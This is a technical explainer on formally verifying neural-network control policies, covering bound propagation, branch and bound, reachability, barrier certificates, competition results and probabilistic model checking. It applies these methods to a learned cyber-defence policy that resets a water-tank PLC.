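The weighted sums are already linear, which leaves the ReLUs. If a neuron's input always stays on one side of zero, its ReLU is linear too. If the input can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the program traps the ReLU between two straight lines:

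$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The program works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron's output with the lower line if its coefficient is positive and the upper line if its coefficient is negative. It then replaces $z$ with the weighted sum that produced it and moves to the previous layer, repeating these steps until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and its smallest value over a box is always at a corner and easy to calculate.

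In the example, neither neuron can switch, so the method gives $D \ge x_1 + x_2 - x_2 - 0.5 = x_1 - 0.5$ and reaches the exact minimum of 0.3 without splitting.

It does less well when neurons can switch. Suppose the alarm strength is measured relative to its usual level, so that $x_2$ runs from −1 to 1, and a different policy has the constant $+0.05$ in place of $-0.5$. The true minimum is then 0.05, which occurs when the alarm is so quiet that both neurons output zero. The first neuron's input ranges from −0.2 to 2 and the second's from −1 to 1, so both need the two lines:

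$$D \ge \alpha\,(x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 + 1) + 0.05$$

Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, and the program can adjust $\alpha$ to get the tightest one. Here the best value is $\alpha = 0.5$, which cancels $x_2$ and leaves $0.5x_1 - 0.45$, or −0.05 at worst. The policy obeys the rule, but this bound is slightly too loose to prove it.

### Branch and bound

In branch and bound, the program first calculates linear bounds for the whole box. If they are inconclusive, it cuts the box in two and tries again on each half. It repeats this until it has proved every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time.

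Splitting the second example at $x_2 = 0$ proves that $D$ is positive in both halves. In the upper half, both neurons pass their inputs through, and $D$ is at least 0.85. In the lower half, the second neuron outputs zero and the first cannot output a negative value, so $D$ is at least 0.05. Smaller pieces help because the two lines bounding the ReLU lie closer to it over a shorter range, and because more neurons stay either on or off throughout a piece.

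Whether the proof succeeds can depend on which side of the box the program cuts. A simple rule cuts the longest side, here $x_2$, and succeeds immediately. Li and colleagues often prefer to multiply the length of each side by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound and cut the side with the largest product. Here the coefficient of $x_2$ is zero, so this rule cuts $x_1$. However finely the program cuts $x_1$, the bound on the piece containing $x_1 = 0.8$ never rises above −0.05. Li and colleagues warn that this rule does not always help.

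Before attempting a proof, the program usually searches briefly for an input that breaks the rule. It starts from many inputs and moves each one in the direction that lowers $D$. The original policy, with its constant of −0.5, provably obeys the rule over the original input range, but would break it if it also had to handle alarm strengths down to −1. The search could then return $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = -1$, where $D$ is −0.5 and the defender would reset the controller close to the limit while the alarm was weakest.

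If the search fails, the program computes linear bounds on the whole box and uses branch and bound only if they are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, which is a large part of why this approach is now the leading one.

### The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared these programs every year since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results from July 2026, when 11 teams entered 13 programs. The organisers ran the programs on cloud machines of equal cost. Each question consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A program earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, received none for leaving a question unanswered, and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

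The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 sets. α,β-CROWN, the program that Li and colleagues describe, came first and settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its two developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, settled 79% and 78%. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, but against only six other programs.

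Several sets involve networks that control a machine or part of a computer system. The bottom of the table lists two sets of image classifiers for comparison.

| Set | Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft which way to turn | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cersyve | Certifies safety of simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
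| LinearizeNN | Steers a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stabilises a small drone | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| NN4Sys | Looks up database records, chooses video quality | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 100% | 95% | 84% |
| ml4acopf | Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 99% | 96% | 58% |
| ViT | Classifies images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% | 56% | 35% |
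| CIFAR-100 | Classifies images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% | 79% | 60% |

The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. Nine programs solved every LinearizeNN question, while α,β-CROWN solved less than two thirds of the ViT questions, even though the LinearizeNN networks have more parameters than the ViT image classifiers. A controller with a handful of inputs gives a verifier far fewer boxes to split. The comparison is rough because the organisers of both image sets removed questions that a basic method could answer.

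In 2017, questions about ACAS Xu took between seconds and days to answer, and some runs never finished. Three programs now answer all 186 within two minutes each, many in a few seconds. The results also show how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that used the same linear bounds without any splitting, proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that the leading programs proved, and 14 of 59 for LinearizeNN.

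These successes apply to particular questions about a network, and the same network can fail others. Forty-seven of the 186 ACAS Xu questions ended in a counterexample. The 2026 competition added 50 questions about whether the networks' outputs always move in the expected direction when an input changes. The leading programs found counterexamples to all 50.

The KTH defender that reads one period of packet counts is close to ACAS Xu in size. It has six inputs, two layers of 128 neurons and seven outputs, or about 18,000 parameters. The version that uses a particle filter has 34 inputs and about 22,000 parameters. Both are well within the size range where the leading verification programs usually succeed, although the difficulty also depends on the property being checked.

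The particle-filter version takes probabilities as inputs rather than packet counts. A proof could therefore show that the policy never resets the first tank when the filter's estimated chance of corruption is below 5%, but it would not show whether that estimate is accurate.

Verification programs can also give wrong answers. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers and α,β-CROWN gave one, while Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none. Possible causes include rounding errors and ordinary programming mistakes. These counts may be too low, because a program loses points for a false claim of safety only if another program produces a counterexample. For a real plant, it would make sense to run at least two independently written programs on each question.

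### Controllers for computer networks

Nobody in the competition checked a cyber-defence policy. The closest published work is on policies that manage network traffic. An early tool, whiRL (2021), checked Pensieve, a reinforcement-learning policy that chooses the quality of streaming video. Each check covered an individual situation that a person had picked. One required that Pensieve not request the highest quality when almost no video is buffered and the connection has a particular low speed.

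Zangooei and colleagues extended such checks to whole ranges of situations. Their tool, diffRL, compares two copies of the same policy, one receiving an input $x$ and the other a slightly changed input $x + s$. For Pensieve, one requirement is that a slightly higher speed reading does not lower the video quality by three or more of its six levels. Six pairs of levels would break this rule, so diffRL runs existing verification programs once for each pair, with a limit of ten minutes, to search for an input at which the two copies choose that pair.

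Two trained versions of Pensieve, one with 103,174 parameters and one with 27,142, performed almost equally well, but about 45% fewer questions went unanswered for the smaller network. A designer who wants a verifiable defender may therefore be able to shrink it with little loss of performance. Using two programs also helped. For the larger network, about 60% of the answers came from only one of them while the other ran out of time.

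Most questions had an answer when each input was limited to the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but the share left unanswered grew as the ranges approached 100%. Pensieve has 19 inputs besides the six that list the available quality levels. The middle 80% of those 19 ranges covers only about 1.4% of their total volume, and an attacker would have good reason to search the rest.

Zangooei and colleagues found the most worrying counterexample in CMARS, a policy that allocates radio capacity on a mobile network. Its inputs are scaled from 0 to 1. When the mobile network was lightly loaded, changing them by at most 0.001 raised the allocation from 3 units to 29. The policy's neural network had only two layers of 32 neurons, so even a small neural network can make unreasonable decisions.

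The same test would suit a cyber defender. An intruder who can send a few extra packets might use them to provoke a reset, so that the defender itself does the damage. An engineer could search for traffic at which the KTH policy waits but would choose the full reset if the counts rose slightly. This search needs only one query because it compares only one pair of actions.

Two findings from the study also apply to cyber-defence policies. Some rules that Pensieve obeyed at one point in training no longer held after further training, so a proof is valid only for the exact network that the program checked. Aurora, a policy that controls how fast a computer sends data, originally used a smooth function instead of ReLU, and many verification programs cannot handle that function. Zangooei and colleagues checked a version retrained with ReLU, so their results do not apply to the original. α,β-CROWN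 can now handle the smooth function directly.

### Harm that no single decision reveals

A single-step proof shows only that the policy follows the stated rule, which may be too weak to keep the plant safe. In the water tank described earlier, a nearness of 0.8 corresponds to a level of 770 or 530 mm. The tiny policy provably never resets beyond those levels, but the proof does not rule out a reset at 765 mm, from which the water can drift to 825 mm and leave the safe envelope. To prevent this, the rule has to start at 0.6, which corresponds to the 740 mm limit calculated earlier. The policy also passes this stricter check, with a minimum of 0.1. The 740 mm limit comes from a model of the tank, which a single-step check does not include.

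Other failures develop over several decisions because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy influences which states it will meet next.

A defender might, for instance, mistake the effects of its own reset for an intrusion. When the operator screens and the workstation reconnect to a PLC after a reset, they could produce a burst of packets. If the policy has learned that such bursts indicate an intrusion, it may reset the PLC repeatedly. Each reset would satisfy the rule "reset a PLC when its traffic is suspicious", but together they could push the water out of its envelope. Training in Le and Stadler's simulator would not have discouraged this, because resets there do not affect the traffic.

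### Rules about things the policy cannot observe

The KTH defender has a more basic problem with any rule about the water, because it observes only packet counts. The earlier rule, for example, allows a reset of the PLC to start only between 560 and 740 mm. If the same six counts can occur at 650 mm and at 790 mm, the policy calculates the same scores and makes the same choice at both levels. It therefore either resets at both and breaks the rule at 790 mm, or resets at neither.

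This gives an exact condition. Let $B$ be the set of observations that can occur while the level is outside the permitted range. The policy obeys the rule if, and only if,

$$\pi(o) \neq \text{reset} \quad \text{for every } o \in B$$

where $\pi(o)$ is the action it chooses after observing $o$. This is a single-step check with $X = B$, and a verification program could run it. The difficulty is how large $B$ is. In Le and Stadler's emulated plant, the ordinary traffic comes from periodic readings and from staff activities that start at random times. Neither depends on the water, so almost any combination of counts can occur at any level, and $B$ contains practically every observation. The only policies that pass are those that practically never reset the PLC.

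In a real plant, traffic and water level might be related, since operators send more commands when a tank is nearly full. This relationship would help only if some observations never occurred at dangerous levels. Reading four periods of counts instead of one does not help if none of them contains information about the water. The particle filter does not help either, because it estimates only whether each tank is normal or corrupted.

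A defender that remembers its own resets can do better, because it can keep to the 180-second gap between them without knowing the water level. But that gap protects the tank only if no attacker is moving the water, and the plant has a defender precisely to handle such an attacker.

The more reliable remedy is to give the policy a water-level reading. An engineer could then restrict that input to the dangerous range, let the six packet counts take any values, and check a network that is only slightly larger. Le and Stadler would have to retrain the defender in a simulator that includes the water, because a policy trained without the water would not learn to use the reading.

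## Proofs about the policy and the plant over time

A policy that reads the water level can still fail over several decisions, because each reset changes the level at which the defender makes its next choice. A closed-loop check covers these effects, so it needs a model of the plant as well as the neural network. The most common method is reachability analysis, which calculates all the states that the plant and network together could reach from a given set of starting states.

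### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of starting states at once, whereas a simulation follows one at a time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a typical cycle. The program bounds the actions the policy could choose anywhere in the current set, using linear bounds like those for a single-step check. It then uses these bounds and the plant's equations to enclose every state the plant could pass through before the next decision. The states at the end of that interval form the set for the next cycle.

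Let $R_t$ be the set at decision $t$, $f$ the plant's equations, $\pi$ the policy, and $w$ a disturbance from some range $W$, such as the drift of the water. Each new set must satisfy

$$R_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x, \pi(x), w) : x \in R_t,\; w \in W \,\}$$

The system is safe up to step $T$ if all these sets, and the states in between, lie inside the safe envelope. A calculated set may be larger than the true one, which keeps the method sound but can make it return "unknown" for a safe system.

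Take the example tank, whose safe envelope is 500 to 800 mm, and suppose the policy resets the PLC again after every 40 seconds of control:

| Time | Event | Possible levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First reset starts | 600–700 mm |
| 60 s | First reset ends | 540–760 mm |
| 100 s | Second reset starts | 560–740 mm |
| 160 s | Second reset ends | 500–800 mm |
| 200 s | Third reset starts | 520–780 mm |
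| 260 s | Third reset ends | 460–840 mm |

A proof over two resets succeeds, but the third reset breaks both limits. The proof succeeds for the first 220 seconds and fails for 221. Because the ranges here are exact, the failed proof reflects a real danger.

A bounded-time proof therefore means little without its time horizon. At one decision every 30 seconds, a proof over 220 seconds covers about seven decisions, whereas a plant's defender would run for months.

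### Why the calculated sets swell

When a plant has several interacting quantities, the exact set of states it can reach is usually too complicated to store, so programs enclose it in a simpler shape. The simplest is a box, which gives each quantity its own range. Suppose a pump moves water between two identical tanks whose levels always add up to 1,300 mm. If each level can lie between 600 and 700 mm, the box allows any total from 1,200 to 1,400 mm. The calculation for the next cycle then includes combinations of levels that cannot occur, and the error carries forward.

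Rotation can be worse, because the smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. Ten such turns, with a new box after each, multiply the area by 1,024, although the true set has not grown. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of a drug-dosing controller, says that closed-loop tools usually cover only a limited time because such errors build up.

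One remedy, as in a single-step check, is to split the starting set and follow each piece separately, but the computation grows exponentially here too. Another is to use shapes that can represent how quantities depend on each other. An octagon adds limits on sums and differences, which is enough to preserve the 1,300 mm total. A Taylor model goes further and writes each quantity as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small error range.

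The choice of shape for representing sets of states can matter more than computing power. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a model four-rotor drone. The tool CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes to prove that the drone reaches the right height and stays there. CORA, which uses curved shapes called polynomial zonotopes, took 33 seconds on the same hardware.

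### Invariants

With 120 seconds of control between resets, the PLC reverses all the drift in each cycle. The set of possible tank levels is the same at the end of a cycle as at the start, so later cycles cannot reach any level that the first could not, and the tank stays safe indefinitely.

This argument rests on an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. An invariant proves safety if it contains all the starting states and lies within the safe envelope. Reachability analysis can find one by continuing until a new set fits inside those it has already calculated:

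$$R_k \subseteq R_0 \cup R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_{k-1}$$

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) gave the first proofs of this kind for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Like the KTH defender, these policies choose from a short list of actions and were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization. In one task, the policy drives a car behind another and chooses at each step whether to speed up or slow down.

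Boxes did not preserve the distance between the cars, so the analysis reported a collision that could not happen. Octagons preserved the distance, but they also recorded how far the cars had travelled. That number grows without limit, so no new set fitted inside the old ones. Bacci and colleagues designed a shape by hand that recorded the distance and ignored the position. With it, and a time limit of five minutes per policy, they proved 20 of 22 policies safe. An engineer verifying a plant would similarly have to leave out quantities that keep growing, such as the total volume pumped since installation.

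When the readings of distance and speed could be wrong by as little as 0.05 units, only 5 of the 22 policies passed. Some of the other 17 may be safe, because the method can time out or give an inconclusive result. The drop is still a concern for a defender whose sensors may be noisy or under attack.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without calculating the sets step by step. It is a function $B$ that assigns a number to each state, with zero as a line that the system cannot cross. If $X_0$ is the set of starting states and $K$ is the safe envelope, $B$ must meet three conditions:

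$$\begin{aligned}
&B(x) \le 0 && \text{for every } x \in X_0\\
&B(x) > 0 && \text{for every } x \notin K\\
&B(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(x') \le 0 && \text{for every state } x' \text{ that can follow } x
\end{aligned}$$

The value of $B(x)$ starts at or below zero and cannot rise above zero as the system runs, but it is above zero in every unsafe state. The states with $B(x) \le 0$ therefore contain an invariant that proves safety.

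For the tank, the state has to include the time since the last reset started. Call this $c$, and let it stop counting at 180 seconds. A certificate for the upper limit is

$$B(h, c) = h - u(c), \qquad u(c) = \begin{cases} 700 + c & \text{if } c \le 60\\ 790 - c/2 & \text{if } 60 < c \le 180 \end{cases}$$

where $u(c)$ is the highest level the water can have at that point in the cycle. At the start, $h$ is at most 700 mm and $c$ is zero, so $B$ is at most zero. The bound $u$ never exceeds 760 mm, so $B$ is positive at every level above 800 mm. During a reset, the water rises by at most 1 mm per second and the bound rises just as fast. Afterwards, they fall together. When the next reset starts, $c$ jumps from 180 to 0, but $u$ is 700 mm at both values, so $B$ does not change. A mirror image of this function covers the lower limit.

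The certificate fails if the gap is 40 seconds. A reset can then start at $c = 100$, with the water at 740 mm. The clock returns to zero, the bound drops to 700 mm, and $B$ jumps from 0 to 40.

Most certificates are harder to write down than this one, so researchers often train a second neural network to act as $B$. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts the network to reduce violations at sampled states, and the verifier searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition. The verifier is necessary because, as *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out, low violations at the samples do not make a function a certificate.

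The verifier is also the bottleneck, because many methods use SMT solvers, which *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes as scaling poorly to deep networks. Li and colleagues show how α,β-CROWN can check the conditions instead, since each reduces to an inequality over a region. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate check. Its training method works with whole sets of states, so the certificate is valid as soon as training converges.

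Failure to find a certificate may mean that the policy is bad or that no policy could be good enough. The maximal controlled invariant set distinguishes these cases because it contains every state from which some choice of actions keeps the system within its limits forever. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) presents a method for computing it with intervals. In the earlier example of an attacker filling the tank, the level of 750 mm was already outside this set.

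### A lasting guarantee from a single-step check

An invariant can also make a single-step check much more valuable. For example, if a rule requires every reset to start with the water level between 560 and 740 mm, and the PLC is healthy whenever it is running, then the whole envelope is an invariant. This is because no permitted reset can take the level outside the envelope, and the PLC moves the water back towards normal between resets.

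This argument does not depend on the details of the neural network, so any policy that passes the single-step check for the rule keeps the tank safe forever, including the two-input policy from the previous section. If the policy is retrained, the single-step check must be repeated, but the analysis of the plant does not.

VerSAILLE applies the same idea to harder systems. *Vancomycert* explains that an engineer first proves a set of permitted control actions safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for physical systems. VerSAILLE then turns that result into a requirement on the neural network alone. Its developers demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance. For a cyber defender, this looks like the most practical route to a proof that holds with no time limit, but the policy's inputs must contain enough information to determine whether the rule applies.

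### The 2026 closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP, the competition that included the quadrotor, has had a category for neural-network controllers for eight years. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks. The plants had 2 to 12 state variables, and no neural network had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The time horizons ranged from under a second to 40 seconds. The organisers do not rank the tools.

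| Benchmark | Plant quantities | Hidden neurons | Decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | Proved by all four tools |
| Unicycle (a simple car) | 4 | 500 | 50 | Proved by three |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | Proved by two |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 30 | Proved by two |
| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 128 | 30 | Proved by all four |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | Unsolved |

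At least one tool reached a definite result on every question in ten of the benchmarks, although one of these, the aircraft benchmark VerticalCAS, was simplified. Some results were counterexamples. For instance, three tools showed that the controller of an airplane model with 12 quantities violates its specification.

The spacecraft's permitted speed depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear limit. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the reachable sets it calculated grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of starting speeds was halved.

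The other unsolved benchmark was a cart that balances a pole. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA proved a version with each starting range cut to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

The KTH policy has 256 hidden neurons, so its size would not be unusual here. Its slow pace would also help, since 50 decisions at 30-second intervals cover 25 minutes of plant time. The training method may matter more. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary navigation controller and 2.3 seconds on one of the same size trained on sets of states instead of single points.

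### An aircraft adviser with a memory

Most of these controllers output continuous quantities such as a force. VerticalCAS is closer to a cyber defender because it picks from a list. Once a second, it gives a pilot one of nine instructions for avoiding another aircraft, such as "do not climb" or "descend". Its previous instruction determines which of nine neural networks it uses next. Each network has three inputs, five layers of 20 neurons and nine output scores.

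The pilot starts about 130 feet above the other aircraft and is descending towards it. The specification requires more than 100 feet of vertical separation at the end of each of the next ten seconds. In most steps, the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations.

With up to three accelerations per step, ten steps allow as many as 59,049 sequences. The tools checked simplified versions instead, one in which the pilot always chose the middle acceleration and another in which the pilot always chose the one that brought the aircraft closer together. In the first version, the tools proved initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second safe and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. In the second, they proved only 19.5 safe. Each run took less than half a second.

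The violations are real, because a pilot could make those choices, but the proofs do not cover every pilot. The worst acceleration at one moment may not be the worst over ten seconds, since a different acceleration could lead to a different instruction later. Similarly, an analysis that fixes a cyber attacker's strategy in advance does not cover every attacker.

Choosing from a list of instructions also creates branches. If a set of states includes some where "do not climb" scores highest and others where "descend" does, the program must follow both. CROWN-Reach avoided this by verifying at each step that only one instruction was possible. A defender that chooses among seven actions ten times could produce up to $7^{10}$ branches, or about 282 million.

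### Faster proofs in 2026

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch and bound to the whole closed loop. Its program, CLIPPER, combines the policy and the plant at every time step into one calculation, so it can split the states at an intermediate step as well as at the start. With the same number of pieces, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter on two benchmarks.

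CLIPPER handled 10 of 12 questions from the 2025 competition, CORA eight and immrax seven. Every tool in the comparison failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. The comparison used versions of the plants that advance in fixed time steps, so the tools could miss a violation between two steps. CLIPPER took 79 seconds on the unicycle and CORA took 13, probably because CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes and is subject to the wrapping effect.

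*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026) introduces FABRIC, which calculates sets of states forwards from the starting states and backwards from the unsafe ones. The system is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe states and the last forward set does not overlap the backward sets. The tank's 740 mm limit for starting a reset, calculated back from the top of the envelope, is a small example of backward analysis.

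Combining forward and backward analysis saves time only on some problems. For the largest unicycle network, forward analysis alone took 49 minutes, while FABRIC took 13 minutes to prove both that the car avoids danger and that it reaches its goal. FABRIC was slower than forward analysis alone on two other benchmarks. It took 26 seconds instead of 3 for the largest network on an easier problem, a cart on a spring, and four hours instead of two for a rotating aircraft.

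When a proof fails, the designer has to fix the policy. Retraining may introduce new faults, and blocking the last action before an accident may be too late. When the attacker was filling the tank, for instance, the defender needed to reset the PLC while the level was at or below 740 mm.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a program that steps back from an unsafe state found by forward analysis until it reaches a point where another action would have avoided the danger. ReachECO works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and assign one action to each, so it can change the action in a few cells without changing the rest.

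ReachECO repaired all five of its cruise-control policies in 19 seconds on average and proved that they stay safe indefinitely. On a small car task, 1,000 simulated runs had shown no unsafe behaviour, but the proof failed after three steps. Changing 39 cells took 42 seconds and made it possible to prove the policy safe. The simulations may have missed a rare accident, or the policy may have been safe all along and the calculated sets too loose to prove it. Either way, the repair is useful to a plant owner who needs a proof, provided the changes do not weaken the defence.

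### What a cyber defender adds

None of the 12 competition benchmarks includes a computer network. The KTH network model has 7,500 states, and a proof about the water would need a set of possible levels for each state that can occur. The defender's packet counts also carry almost no information about the water, and better set shapes would not supply it. A verification program can therefore rarely rule out a reset, so it has to follow the tank through one reset after another until the calculated level leaves the envelope.

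The benchmarks' disturbances are also mild compared with an attacker. In the unicycle benchmark, the disturbance changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001. Reachability analysis can include an attacker by adding every possible attacker move to $W$. This covers even an attacker who watches the defender and adapts, but it makes the reachable set much larger. If the attacker regains control of the PLC right after a reset, the tank's upper bound at the end of a 120-second gap is 880 mm instead of 700 mm. Keeping the water level safe then depends on responding well to the attacker's moves, which is a problem for game theory.

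Finally, a reset switches the control law. The water follows different equations while the PLC restarts, so the analysis has to switch equations at the right moment. Engineers have worked on this problem for years by resetting controllers on a timer instead of using a learned defender.

### Resets on a timer

*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) relies on the inertia of physical processes. Even an attacker with full control of a plant needs time to push it into an unsafe state, so a restart within that time can prevent harm without anyone detecting the attack.

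Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018), in *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*, turn this into a schedule. The system periodically reloads a trusted copy of its software, and a safety controller then brings the plant back to a safe state before normal operation resumes. Invariants determine the longest time the plant can operate between reloads and the longest time recovery can take. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) describes one such design, in which all outside connections stay off during recovery and a separate hardware timer triggers the next restart.

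In the example tank, this protection can keep the PLC off the network most of the time. Suppose an attacker takes over as soon as the PLC reconnects and raises the water from 700 mm at 1 mm per second. The water can rise another 60 mm during the restart, so the restart must begin within 40 seconds to keep the level at or below 800 mm. The safety controller then needs up to 200 seconds to bring the water back to 700 mm. In the worst case, the PLC is connected for only 40 of every 300 seconds, or 13% of the time.

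This proof holds for any defender that restarts the PLC within the 40 seconds and lets the recovery finish, so nobody has to verify the defender's neural network. However, a defender that makes one decision every 30 seconds has almost no choice about when to restart the PLC, because it must do so at its first decision after each reconnection. In a slower process, where neither the attacker nor the drift can change the water level faster than 0.1 mm per second, the PLC can stay connected for 940 seconds at a time. The defender then has about 31 decisions in which to choose when to restart the PLC, and the PLC is connected for at least 78% of a full cycle.

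## Bounds on the probability of disruption

A proof that covers every possible run fails if a single run is unsafe, however unlikely. Suppose a defender occasionally resets the tank's PLC for no reason. Eventually two resets will occur in a row, and the water may then leave its safe envelope, so no proof of complete safety can succeed. An engineer may still want to know whether to expect this once a week or once in a thousand years. Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a system with random behaviour reaches an unsafe state.

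### From a policy to a Markov chain

Once training is over, the policy $\pi$ determines the defender's action. If the model also fixes how the attacker behaves, no choices remain and the Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to others with known probabilities:

$$P(s' \mid s) = T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))$$

Let $v_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is itself unsafe, and 0 if $s$ is safe and $k = 0$. In all other cases,

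$$v_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, v_{k-1}(s')$$

A program starts with $k = 0$ and works upwards.

Suppose the tank's defender decides once a minute and resets the PLC needlessly with probability 0.01 each time. There is no attacker. A reset can raise the water by up to 60 mm, and a minute of normal control lowers it by 30 mm until it is back at 700 mm. The chain needs only four safe states, one for each value that the highest possible level can take when the defender decides:

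| Highest possible level | After a minute of control (probability 0.99) | After a reset (probability 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 700 mm | 700 mm | 760 mm |
| 730 mm | 700 mm | 790 mm |
| 760 mm | 730 mm | 820 mm, unsafe |
| 790 mm | 760 mm | 850 mm, unsafe |

If the water starts at 700 mm, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a day is about 13%, and the average time to reach one is about a week. These figures are pessimistic, because in the chain the water always drifts towards the limit at full speed. The example requirement from earlier, a 99.9% chance of staying within the limits for a day, would allow only about one needless reset in 1,200 decisions.

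Nearly all the risk comes from two resets in a row. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of such pairs is

$$525{,}600 \times 0.01^2 \approx 53$$

### Errors that come in clusters

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that one error makes the next no more likely. If $r$ is the probability that a needless reset is followed by another, the expected number of pairs is $525{,}600 \times 0.01 \times r$. In all three cases below, 1% of decisions are needless resets:

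| How the errors occur | Pairs per year |
|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 53 |
| Only during the busiest 5% of the time, in long stretches, with probability 0.2 per decision | 1,051 |
| With a 30% chance that one needless reset leads straight to another | 1,577 |

The last case could arise if the defender mistook the burst of packets after a reset for an intrusion. The average error rate alone would not distinguish this case from the first, even though the tank is in danger about four times a day instead of once a week. Enforcing the 180-second gap between resets would eliminate the pairs in every row.

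The 1% figure applies to ordinary traffic, and an attacker who provokes resets can make disruption much more likely. The same chain reaches an unsafe state after 5.6 minutes on average if each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and after two minutes if every attempt succeeds.

### Tools for trained policies

PRISM and Storm are widely used probabilistic model checkers. An engineer describes the system in PRISM's modelling language, which Storm can also read, and states the requirement in a probabilistic temporal logic. Neither program was designed for neural policies. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool of the same name that builds the Markov chain from a trained network. The tool starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its action, and adds only the states that this action can lead to. It repeats this for every new state and then passes the finished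 chain to Storm.

The network's size hardly matters here, because COOL-MC only has to run it once per state. The number of states is the obstacle, as tests on a laptop with 8 GB of memory showed:

| Task | States before fixing the policy | States in the chain | Time to build the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds | Solved |
| Avoiding obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1.08 million | 1.00 million | 52 minutes | Solved |
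| Avoiding obstacles, 11 × 11 grid | 1.89 million | 1.77 million | 65 minutes | Solved |
| Avoiding obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3.15 million | 2.99 million | 110 minutes | Failed |

Fixing the policy makes the model easier to check even when it removes few states. On the 10 × 10 grid, fixing the policy cut the number of transitions between states from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full model but checked the resulting chain in under four minutes.

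The KTH network model has 7,500 states, which is small by this standard. Adding the water level of one tank, from 500 to 800 mm in steps of 10 mm, would give 232,500 states. Adding the levels of both tanks would give 7.2 million, more than COOL-MC could handle on that laptop, though it could handle more states on a larger computer.

The KTH defender's observations are harder to handle. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses *COOL-MC* to check a policy that sees only part of the state, but each state in its model always produces the same observation. In the KTH plant, one state can produce any of a vast number of packet counts, so building the chain requires the probability of each defender action in each state.

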